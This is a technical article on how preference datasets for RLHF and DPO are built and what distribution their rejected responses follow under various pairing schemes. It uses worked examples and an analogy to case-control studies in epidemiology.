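# What rejected responses in preference data sample, and how biased sampling distorts learned rewards

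## How preference data are made and what is learned from them

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a note of which one a labeller preferred. The labeller may be a person or another language model. The preferred response is called the *chosen* response and the other the *rejected* response. Developers use these records late in training, once a language model can follow instructions to some extent, to move it towards the answers labellers prefer. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

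A "rejected" label means only that a response lost a comparison. The response's quality, its source and the response it lost to depend on the sampling scheme, meaning the rules the dataset's builders use to generate, pair and label candidates and to choose which pairs to keep.

### From one prompt to a stored pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline behind a widely used public dataset. For each prompt, the pipeline randomly selects four different models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. Each model also receives a randomly drawn "principle", an extra instruction to be truthful or helpful, for example, so that the answers differ more. GPT-4 then receives all four answers together and scores each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Roughly 64,000 prompts yield about 256,000 scored responses.

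*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) turns these scores into pairs. The response with the highest mean score becomes the chosen one, and one of the remaining three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. Tunstall and colleagues picked at random instead of always taking the lowest-scored answer because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. Suppose the four answers about the night sky have mean scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5. The 4.5 answer is chosen, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. If the 4.25 answer is drawn, the dataset stores a good explanation as "rejected". The dataset keeps only the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, which is the prompt, the winner and the loser, and discards the scores and the other two answers.

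Pairing often works differently with human labellers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then used every pair in the ranking. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The same response can therefore be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. In a ranking of four, for example, the second-ranked response wins two comparisons and loses one. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a different labeller could have reversed many of the pairs.

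Preference datasets also differ in which models write the responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares UltraFeedback's pairs with "on-policy" pairs, for which the model in training writes both responses and an automatic ranker called PairRM picks the better one. Some recent pairs are labeled without comparing the responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the training data for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses in these pairs to widen the contrast. DPO pairs still typically come from a varied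 pool of models, with a language model as judge, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026).

### The base distribution and the reference policy

The base distribution $\mu$ is the distribution of candidate responses before labelling, with $\mu(y \mid x)$ the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In UltraFeedback it is a mixture, sampled by picking one of the 17 models at random, picking a principle, and generating a response. The four candidates for a prompt are not strictly independent draws from this mixture, because they always come from four different models. The Qwen pairs in Olmo 3's data have no base distribution in this sense, because the label is chosen first and determines which model writes the response.

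The reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model that training starts from, and the training objective keeps the new model close to it. It is part of training, not data collection. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that gives each possible action a probability; here it just means a language model.

Theoretical accounts often treat the two as one. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, write the making of a data point as a product, which in the notation used here is

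$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \rho(x)\;\mu(y_1 \mid x)\;\mu(y_2 \mid x)\;P(c \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $c$ records which response won. They add that the reference policy generally writes both responses, so that $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues (2023), *Direct Preference Optimization*, makes the same assumption. For cases where the model that wrote the responses is out of reach, it recommends building a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

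Preference data may contain no responses from the model being trained, as was the case for Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Mistral-7B is not among UltraFeedback's 17 models, and no step of the DPO data collection sampled from it. Cost is part of the reason, since anyone can reuse the quarter of a million existing scored responses for a new model. Cui and colleagues also wanted responses of uneven quality, and they mixed model families and sizes so that no single writing style would reliably go with high scores.

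The distribution that responses are sampled from, $\mu$, can differ from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even when a laboratory samples from its own models. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models with only supervised training, but some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, while the training penalty was still computed against the supervised model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ separately and studies how each affects the trained policy.

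### From pairs to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Since labellers disagree, the usual description of a label is a probability. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

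The expression $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. These differences add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time.

Nobody observes the true rewards, so the developer fits a network $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, to the dataset $D$ of triples. The reward-model loss is

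$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. Each pair contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label that actually occurred. A network that puts the winner 2 points ahead pays 0.13 for that pair; one that puts the loser 2 points ahead pays 2.13.

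RLHF then looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

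$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is because, for a fixed prompt $x$, writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 80% and response B 20%, and B's reward is 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives B about 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr, it gives B more than 99.9%.

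The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes it hopeless to compute for a language model. DPO gets round this by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and the reward-model loss turns into the DPO loss:

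$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the reward that the trainable policy implies, without the term that cancels.

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls proportionally more.

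The base distribution $\mu$ appears in neither loss. It acts only through $D$, by deciding which pairs turn up and how often.

### What the data can pin down

The cancellation of $Z(x)$ is one case of a general fact. Add any number $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt. The difference in the Bradley–Terry formula stays as it was, because

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2)+f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

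Adding $f(x)$ to the reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and the factors cancel. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards that differ in this way equivalent. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model before reinforcement learning so that answers written by labellers scored zero on average. Because $f(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, a learned reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first prompt got the better answer.

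The size of that added number is therefore not *identifiable*. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data collected under the given sampling scheme would determine it. Suppose a scheme only ever pairs response A with B and C with D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited labels would determine the score difference between A and B and between C and D, but not between A and C, because adding 10 points to the scores of both C and D leaves every prediction about the data unchanged. If some pairs also compare B with C, all the differences become identifiable. Chen and colleagues rule out the simplest failures of this kind by assuming that $\mu$ gives every response a nonzero probability.

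Several methods aim to learn another quantity, the density ratio, which is the probability of a response under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Suppose an answer makes up 30% of the chosen responses to a prompt and 20% of all candidates (the base distribution). Its chosen-to-base density ratio is 1.5. Multiplying each answer's base probability by this ratio recovers the distribution of chosen responses. The choice of denominator matters, because if the same answer makes up 10% of the rejected responses, its chosen-to-rejected ratio is 3.

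Estimating a ratio between two distributions requires samples from both. A preference dataset contains chosen responses but often lacks an unfiltered sample from the base distribution, because labelling has sorted the candidates into chosen and rejected, and a rule like Zephyr's has discarded half of them. The question is whether a method that needs samples from the base distribution can validly use rejected responses when it has nothing else.

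The direct imitation learning method of Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, treats rejected responses as draws from the reference policy, which they assume wrote the candidates. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, regard the base distribution as a mixture of preferred and unpreferred responses, so removing the preferred ones leaves the unpreferred ones. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) also uses a mixture of the two. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, argue that the source of the responses does not matter when the Bradley–Terry model is true, because fitting it then recovers the preferences between all the responses that the dataset compares. Munos, Valko and colleagues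 (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, hold that the learned reward depends on the policy that generated the compared responses.

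## What distribution the rejected responses follow

A short calculation gives the distribution of the rejected responses for the common sampling schemes. The simplest scheme draws both candidates in a pair independently from the base distribution $\mu$. The candidates can also come from different distributions, but Zhang and Ranganath note in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) that they share one in many public datasets.

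### Two draws and one label

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The probability that the first draw is $y$, the second is $y'$, and $y$ wins is $\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,P(y \succ y')$. Adding this up over every possible opponent gives $\mu(y)\,w(y)$, where

$$w(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

is the win rate of $y$, the probability that it beats a fresh draw from $\mu$. A response that meets an identical copy of itself wins half the time. Since $y$ could equally well have been the second draw, the total doubles, provided the labeller does not favour one position. The chosen responses therefore follow $p_+$ and the rejected ones follow $p_-$, with

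$$p_+(y) = 2\mu(y)\,w(y), \qquad p_-(y) = 2\mu(y)\,\big(1-w(y)\big).$$

The two add up to $2\mu(y)$, so their average is $\mu$. This is because every candidate in a comparison becomes either a chosen or a rejected response, so pooling the two sets recovers all the candidates. Higuchi and Suzuki assume a mixture of this kind, in which preferred responses make up the same share $t$ of the base distribution for every prompt. With pairs of independent draws, that share is always one half.

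Neither the chosen nor the rejected responses follow $\mu$ on their own unless every response wins exactly half its comparisons. If some responses win more often than others, the rejected set contains too many weak responses and too few strong ones, and collecting more data does not change that.

Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, a response can be at most twice as common among the chosen responses as in $\mu$. A model that imitates the chosen responses can therefore at most double the probability of a good answer under $\mu$. Zhang and Ranganath prove that fine-tuning on preferred responses alone need not reach the highest available win rate, whereas methods that optimise the win rate directly can.

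The formulas also cover InstructGPT's practice of ranking several responses and using every pair, as long as the ranked responses are independent draws from $\mu$, because any two of them are then independent draws as well. The formulas do not cover pairs whose two responses come from different distributions. For those pairs, the distributions of chosen and rejected responses average to the midpoint of the two source distributions, but $w$ no longer describes a response's probability of being chosen, because each response is compared only with responses from the other source.

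### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with strengths 1, 2 and 4. A strength is $e^{r}$, so the ratio of two strengths gives the odds that one response beats the other, and C beats A 80% of the time. A's win rate is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.3 \times \tfrac13 + 0.2 \times \tfrac15 = 0.39.$$

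| Response | Strength | Base | Win rate | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ base | Chosen ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| C | 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1.40 | 2.33 |

A is the worst response but also the most common among the chosen ones, because the base distribution $\mu$ produces so much of it. A random draw from the chosen responses beats a fresh draw from $\mu$ only 53% of the time. To estimate quality, we have to divide each response's frequency among the chosen by another frequency, and the estimate depends on which one we use. The true ratio of C's strength to A's is 4. Dividing by frequency among the rejected responses gives 2.33/0.64, or 3.65, while dividing by frequency under $\mu$ gives 1.40/0.78, or 1.79.

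So if a method's formula requires base samples but we use rejected responses instead, the method will estimate 3.65 rather than the formula's correct output of 1.79. In this example, 3.65 happens to be closer to the true strength ratio, but it is still an estimate of a different quantity.

In this example, 38% of pairs consist of two identical responses, and a dataset builder would probably discard those pairs. Discarding them changes the chosen distribution to (0.23, 0.39, 0.39) and the rejected distribution to (0.58, 0.29, 0.13). Their average is (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), which is no longer $\mu$, and the comparison of C with A rises from 3.65 to 7.71. This hardly affects essays, because two independent draws of a long answer almost never coincide, but it can affect prompts with one-word or one-number answers.

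### Two kinds of control

Epidemiologists have dealt with the difference between 3.65 and 1.79 for decades in case-control studies, which start from the outcome. Investigators collect people who have a disease (the cases) and people to compare them with (the controls), then look back at what each group was exposed to. This way, they don't have to follow a huge population for years waiting for a few people to fall ill.

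The controls can come from people who did not get the disease or from the whole population, in which case some controls may also be cases. Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies*, call the first design case-control sampling and the second case-population sampling. In a preference dataset, the chosen responses are the cases, the rejected responses correspond to healthy controls, and the "exposure" is the response itself. An unlabelled sample from $\mu$ would supply population controls.

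*Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 2,000 of 10,000 exposed women fall ill, a risk of 20%, and 1,000 of 10,000 unexposed women fall ill, a risk of 10%. Among the cases, exposed women outnumber unexposed women 2 to 1. Among the women who stay healthy, 8,000 are exposed and 9,000 are not, so a study that draws its controls from them reports the odds ratio, 2 ÷ (8/9) = 2.25. The whole population has equal numbers of exposed and unexposed women, so a study that draws its controls from everyone reports the risk ratio, 2.0. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2021) proves the general versions of both results. Most modern studies draw controls from the people still healthy when each case occurs, which gives 2.11 in Pearce's example, but this method can't be applied to preference data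 because they have no follow-up period.

The answers from healthy controls and population controls converge as the disease gets rarer. With risks of 2% and 1%, there are 9,800 and 9,900 healthy women, and healthy controls give a ratio of 2.02. With risks of 40% and 20%, which Pearce assigns to the men in the example, healthy controls give 2.67. Population controls give 2.0 in both cases. When few people fall ill (the rare-disease condition), the healthy are nearly the whole population, so it hardly matters which group supplies the controls.

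In the three-response example, the win rate corresponds to the risk. C's win rate is 70% and A's is 39%, so the risk ratio is 1.79 and the odds ratio is 3.65. The odds ratio approximates the risk ratio when the outcome is rare, but half of all candidates in a pairwise dataset win.

Investigators accept the odds ratio because they can compute it without knowing how common the disease is. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) discusses a French study of benfluorex, a diabetes drug, and heart valve disease. Of 27 patients with the disease, 19 had taken the drug; of 54 controls, 3 had. The raw odds ratio is about 40, which falls to 17 after adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of a related drug. Of the 22 people in the study who took the drug, 19 (86%) were ill, but that percentage doesn't estimate the drug's risk, because the investigators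 chose a sample in which a third of the people were ill. If they had recruited ten times as many controls with the same rate of drug use, the 86% would have dropped to 39%, but the raw odds ratio would still be about 40.

The same thing happens with preference pairs. Dividing $p_+(y)$ by $p_-(y)$ cancels $\mu(y)$ and leaves $w(y)/(1-w(y))$, the odds that $y$ beats a fresh draw. These odds don't depend directly on how often the base distribution produces $y$, or on the number of chosen responses per rejected one. (This symmetry of the odds ratio is also why logistic regression works on case-control data.) The odds still depend on $\mu$ indirectly, because $w(y)$ is an average over opponents drawn from $\mu$.

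That average is why the result is 3.65 when the strengths differ by a factor of 4. Against any single opponent, C's odds of winning are exactly 4 times A's. Against B, C's odds are 2 and A's are 1/2. Averaging the win probabilities over opponents before converting them to odds gives a smaller ratio. Epidemiologists call the odds ratio "non-collapsible" for this reason. Coston and Kennedy give an example without confounding in which a treatment divides the odds of an outcome by 45 among women and among men, but by only about 30 in the two groups together. To recover the 4, an analyst has to know which opponent each response met, and pooling the responses into chosen and rejected piles discards that information.

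### Best of n against a random other

Many datasets start from more than two candidates. A labeller or a reward model picks the best of $n$, and the builders pair it with one of the others at random, as Zephyr's did with $n = 4$. Let $b_n(y)$ be the probability that the pick is $y$. On average the $n$ candidates include $n\mu(y)$ copies of $y$. The pick removes $b_n(y)$ of them, and the rejected response is equally likely to be any of the $n-1$ candidates left. Hence

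$$p_-(y) = \frac{n\,\mu(y) - b_n(y)}{n-1}.$$

For $n=2$ this is the earlier formula. The argument only counts candidates, so it holds even if they are not independent or the picker is poor. It therefore applies to Zephyr's pairs, where the four candidates always come from four different models, as long as $\mu$ is the mixture over models. Rearranging the formula shows that $\mu$ is a mixture of one part chosen responses to $n-1$ parts rejected responses. For Zephyr the ratio is one to three, so mixing chosen and rejected responses equally would give the chosen ones too much weight.

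How quickly the rejected responses approach $\mu$ depends on the picks. For a picker who always finds the true best, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give

$$b_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a base response is no better than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of $n$ is $y$ when all $n$ candidates are no better than $y$ but not all of them are worse. In the example C wins whenever it turns up at all, so $b_n(C) = 1 - 0.8^n$. The rejected responses are then distributed as follows.

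| n | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Base distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The remaining gap, $\mu(y) - p_-(y)$, equals $\big(b_n(y)-\mu(y)\big)/(n-1)$, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. A large $n$ has the same effect as a rare disease in a case-control study. When only one candidate in 64 wins, the other 63 are nearly the full set.

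Pukdee and colleagues prove a related result about whole pairs. Best-of-$n$ data differs by at most a constant divided by $n-1$ from idealised data in which the rejected response is drawn independently from $\mu$. Both schemes discard pairs of identical responses. If the builders did that in the three-response example, C would never be rejected, and for large $n$ the other two responses' shares of the rejected data would approach 0.625 and 0.375, which are their probabilities under $\mu$ rescaled to sum to 1.

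There is a catch that the three-response example hides. C makes up a fifth of the base distribution, so a large batch contains many copies of it, and most of them lose to another copy. Long responses rarely repeat. Suppose instead that no two candidates are equally good. A response better than a fraction $F$ of the base distribution then wins its batch with probability $F^{n-1}$, and its density among the rejected responses, relative to $\mu$, is

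$$\frac{p_-(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,\big(1 - F^{\,n-1}\big).$$

With $n=64$, the rejected-to-base ratio is 1.02 for a middling response but 0.48 for one that beats 99% of the base distribution. Nearly all chosen responses come from that top end. The median chosen response has $F^n = 1/2$, so it is only about half as common among the rejected responses as in $\mu$, both at $n=64$ and at $n=6{,}400$. Raising $n$ shrinks the region that rejected responses undersample, but the chosen responses move into it at the same rate. For a typical chosen response, the chosen-to-rejected ratio therefore stays about twice the chosen-to-base ratio, however large $n$ is.

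Pearce notes a similar problem in epidemiology, where a disease can be rare overall but common in some subgroups. The problem's importance for language models depends on the task. If a prompt has many equally good answers, such as correct solutions to an arithmetic problem, most of them lose at random and remain among the rejected responses, as C does.

### Best against worst

Some builders pair the best of $n$ with the worst of $n$. At $n=2$ this is an ordinary comparison, and from there it moves away from $\mu$. The probability that the worst of $n$ is $y$ mirrors the formula for the best:

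$$\big(1-F^-(y)\big)^n - \big(1-F(y)\big)^n.$$

With four candidates, the rejected responses in the example are 94% A, 6% B and 0.2% C, and the share of A approaches 100% as $n$ grows. The counting argument fails because the dataset contains neither all the candidates nor a random sample of the losers. The builders discarded the $n-2$ candidates ranked between the best and the worst, and reweighting the chosen and rejected responses can't recover them.

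Pukdee and colleagues represent the comparisons as a graph, with a line between any two responses that are compared. When the rejected response is drawn independently from the base model, the graph for large $n$ is a star, with a line from the best response to each of the others. When the rejected response is the worst of $n$, the graph for large $n$ has only one line, between the best response and the worst. In the example, B, which makes up 30% of the model's responses, then disappears from the data.

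The size of the density ratio depends on how the rejected response is chosen. With the same four candidates and the same perfect labeller, C's chosen-to-rejected ratio is about 87 times A's if the rejected response is a random loser, and about 5,500 times A's if it is the worst response. In both cases, C has the highest ratio, followed by B and then A.

### When the ratio still ranks responses correctly

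For a single pair of independent draws, a response's chosen-to-rejected ratio is $w/(1-w)$, where $w$ is its win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a higher score means a higher win rate, so the ratio orders responses by score. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends this to pairs taken from longer rankings.

They assume $k$ independent candidates from one base distribution, ranked without error by an underlying quality, with no ties. The response in position $i$ (1 is best) then has density

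$$p_i(y) = \frac{k!}{(i-1)!\,(k-i)!}\;\mu(y)\,F(y)^{k-i}\,\big(1-F(y)\big)^{i-1},$$

since $k-i$ of the other candidates must be worse than $y$ and $i-1$ must be better. The builders decide how to turn rankings into pairs. Let $W_i$ be the share of chosen responses that come from position $i$, and $L_i$ the share of rejected responses that do. Haldar and colleagues say that a scheme has *rank-favored weights* if

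$$W_i L_j \ge W_j L_i \quad \text{whenever } i < j.$$

A higher position must supply at least as many chosen responses per rejected response as a lower position. Their lemma states that under this condition a better response never has a lower chosen-to-rejected ratio than a worse one.

The proof rests on the fact that $p_i(y)/p_j(y)$, for $i<j$, is proportional to $\big(F(y)/(1-F(y))\big)^{j-i}$, which rises with quality. Better responses are relatively more likely to be found in the higher position. Take a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$. The difference $p_+(y)\,p_-(y') - p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$ splits into one term for each pair of positions:

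$$\big(W_iL_j - W_jL_i\big)\big(p_i(y)\,p_j(y') - p_i(y')\,p_j(y)\big).$$

The condition makes the first bracket non-negative, and the fact about positions makes the second non-negative. Dividing by the rejected densities gives the result.

Pairing the best response with a random one, pairing the best with the worst, and using every pair from a ranking all meet the condition. Other pairing schemes can violate it. Suppose the builders rank five candidates and store two pairs, the best over the second and the fourth over the fifth. A response that beats 60% of the base distribution often finishes second, where it is rejected, and its chosen-to-rejected ratio is 0.76. A response that beats only 40% often finishes fourth, where it is chosen, and its ratio is 1.31. The worse response therefore has the higher ratio, even though every label in the dataset is correct.

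The assumption that both responses come from a single base distribution matters just as much. If a strong model writes one response in each pair and a weak model writes the other, the weak model's best answer may lose every comparison even though it is better than the strong model's worst answer, because it is only compared with the strong model's output. The strong model's worst answer may still beat everything the weak model normally produces. The ratio then ranks the strong model's worst answer above the weak model's best, although the weak model's is better.

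The data in Haldar and colleagues' own experiments are susceptible to this problem. Five model configurations each write one response to every prompt, and before filtering, the response from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ranked last on 80% of prompts. The lemma does not cover such data, so the proof no longer guarantees the ranking. Training on them still improved the ranking, so a mixture of sources need not ruin it in practice. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average correlation between the model's ranking of responses and the target ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.49 with one version of their method.

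## The view that rejected responses can stand in for the base distribution

Direct imitation learning (DIL) trains a language model to reproduce the distribution of the chosen responses. The derivation requires samples from the reference policy, and Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses instead. Rejected responses include too many weak answers to be a fair sample of the base distribution, and how much this matters depends on how the method uses them.

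### Reward learning as imitation

The argument for DIL begins with RLHF. At $\beta=1$, the best policy for a reward $r_\phi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\phi}$. Suppose we fit the reward so that this policy gives the chosen responses as much probability as possible. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the reward, each chosen response contributes

$$-r_\phi(x,y_w) + \log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)}$$

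to the loss. The sum is $Z(x)$ again, which is too large to compute, so Xiao and colleagues replace the reference policy inside it with a distribution that puts half its probability on $y_w$ and half on $y_l$. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

$$-r_\phi(x,y_w) + \log\big(e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y_l)}\big) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the reward-model loss. They conclude that fitting a reward model already amounts to imitating the chosen responses, and that reinforcement learning then copies the result into a policy that is cheap to sample from.

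The two-point approximation changes the optimal policy, though. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if the reference policy is the base distribution, the exact loss is lowest when the policy matches the chosen responses, of which C makes up 28%. The reward-model loss is lowest at the true Bradley–Terry strengths, and the policy built from those gives C 42%. These policies differ because averaging the logarithm of a two-response sum differs from taking the logarithm of the full sum. So RLHF with a well-fitted reward shifts the policy further than imitating the chosen responses would, even at $\beta=1$.

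DIL itself does not need this step. It drops the Bradley–Terry model and looks for the policy that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p_+)$, where $p_+$ is the distribution of chosen responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalises a model for giving little probability to anything labellers chose, so a model that cannot fit everything spreads its probability widely. DIL's objective penalises a model for producing responses that are rare among the chosen ones, so the model concentrates on the common ones.

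Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns DIL's goal into

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This is the RLHF objective at $\beta=1$, with a log density ratio as the reward. To use it, we need the chosen-to-reference ratio.

### Replacing the reference samples

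Estimating two densities separately and dividing one by the other compounds the errors in both, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the ratio directly, by default with a 2009 method called least-squares importance fitting. Let $g(y)$ be a guess at the ratio. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_+}\big[g(y)\big].$$

Each response $y$ contributes $\tfrac12\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,g(y)^2-p_+(y)\,g(y)$ to the loss. This is a parabola in $g(y)$ with its minimum at $g(y)=p_+(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Computing the loss requires only samples from the two distributions, not their densities.

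The dataset supplies the samples from $p_+$. For the other average, Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses, which they regard as an acceptable approximation to reference samples. They say that pooling chosen and rejected responses would also be possible, but they prefer the rejected ones alone because the aim is to make rejected responses less likely and because they find that this works well in practice.

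One more step removes the separate ratio model. The best policy for the objective is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by the true ratio. That product is $p_+$, which already sums to one, so no normalising constant appears and the trained policy's own ratio to the reference, $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, can take the place of $g$:

$$L_{\text{DIL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\tfrac12\,\rho(y_l)^2-\rho(y_w)\Big].$$

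DIL's loss depends on the level of each probability, whereas DPO's depends only on their relative change. Suppose training halves the chosen response's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a quarter of its starting value. DPO's loss falls, because the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one has doubled. DIL's loss rises from −0.50 to −0.47. When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, the probability of chosen responses fell less under DIL than under DPO, as expected.

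### DPO as a contrastive estimator with one negative

Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO from the same framework. The derivation uses noise-contrastive estimation, an older method that learns about a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from "noise" drawn from another distribution. With equal amounts of data and noise, the best classifier's log-odds for an item are the log density ratio of data to noise. Contrastive predictive coding adapts this by training a model to pick the one real item from a set that also contains one or more noise items, called negatives.

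With one negative, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(f(y_w)-f(y_l)\big)$ for a scoring function $f$. To see what $f$ learns, suppose that of two items $a$ and $b$, one comes from $p_+$ and the other, independently, from a noise distribution $q$. The odds that $a$ is the real one are

$$\frac{p_+(a)\,q(b)}{p_+(b)\,q(a)},$$

so the best score is $\log\big(p_+(y)/q(y)\big)$ plus any number that depends only on the prompt. Taking $q$ to be the reference policy and writing $f$ as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives the DPO loss. On this reading, DPO estimates the chosen-to-reference ratio and the rejected response is its single negative.

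This interpretation holds only at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the same loss multiplies the reference policy by the tenth power of the ratio. In the three-response example, the trained policy would then produce C 88% of the time, though C makes up 28% of the chosen responses.

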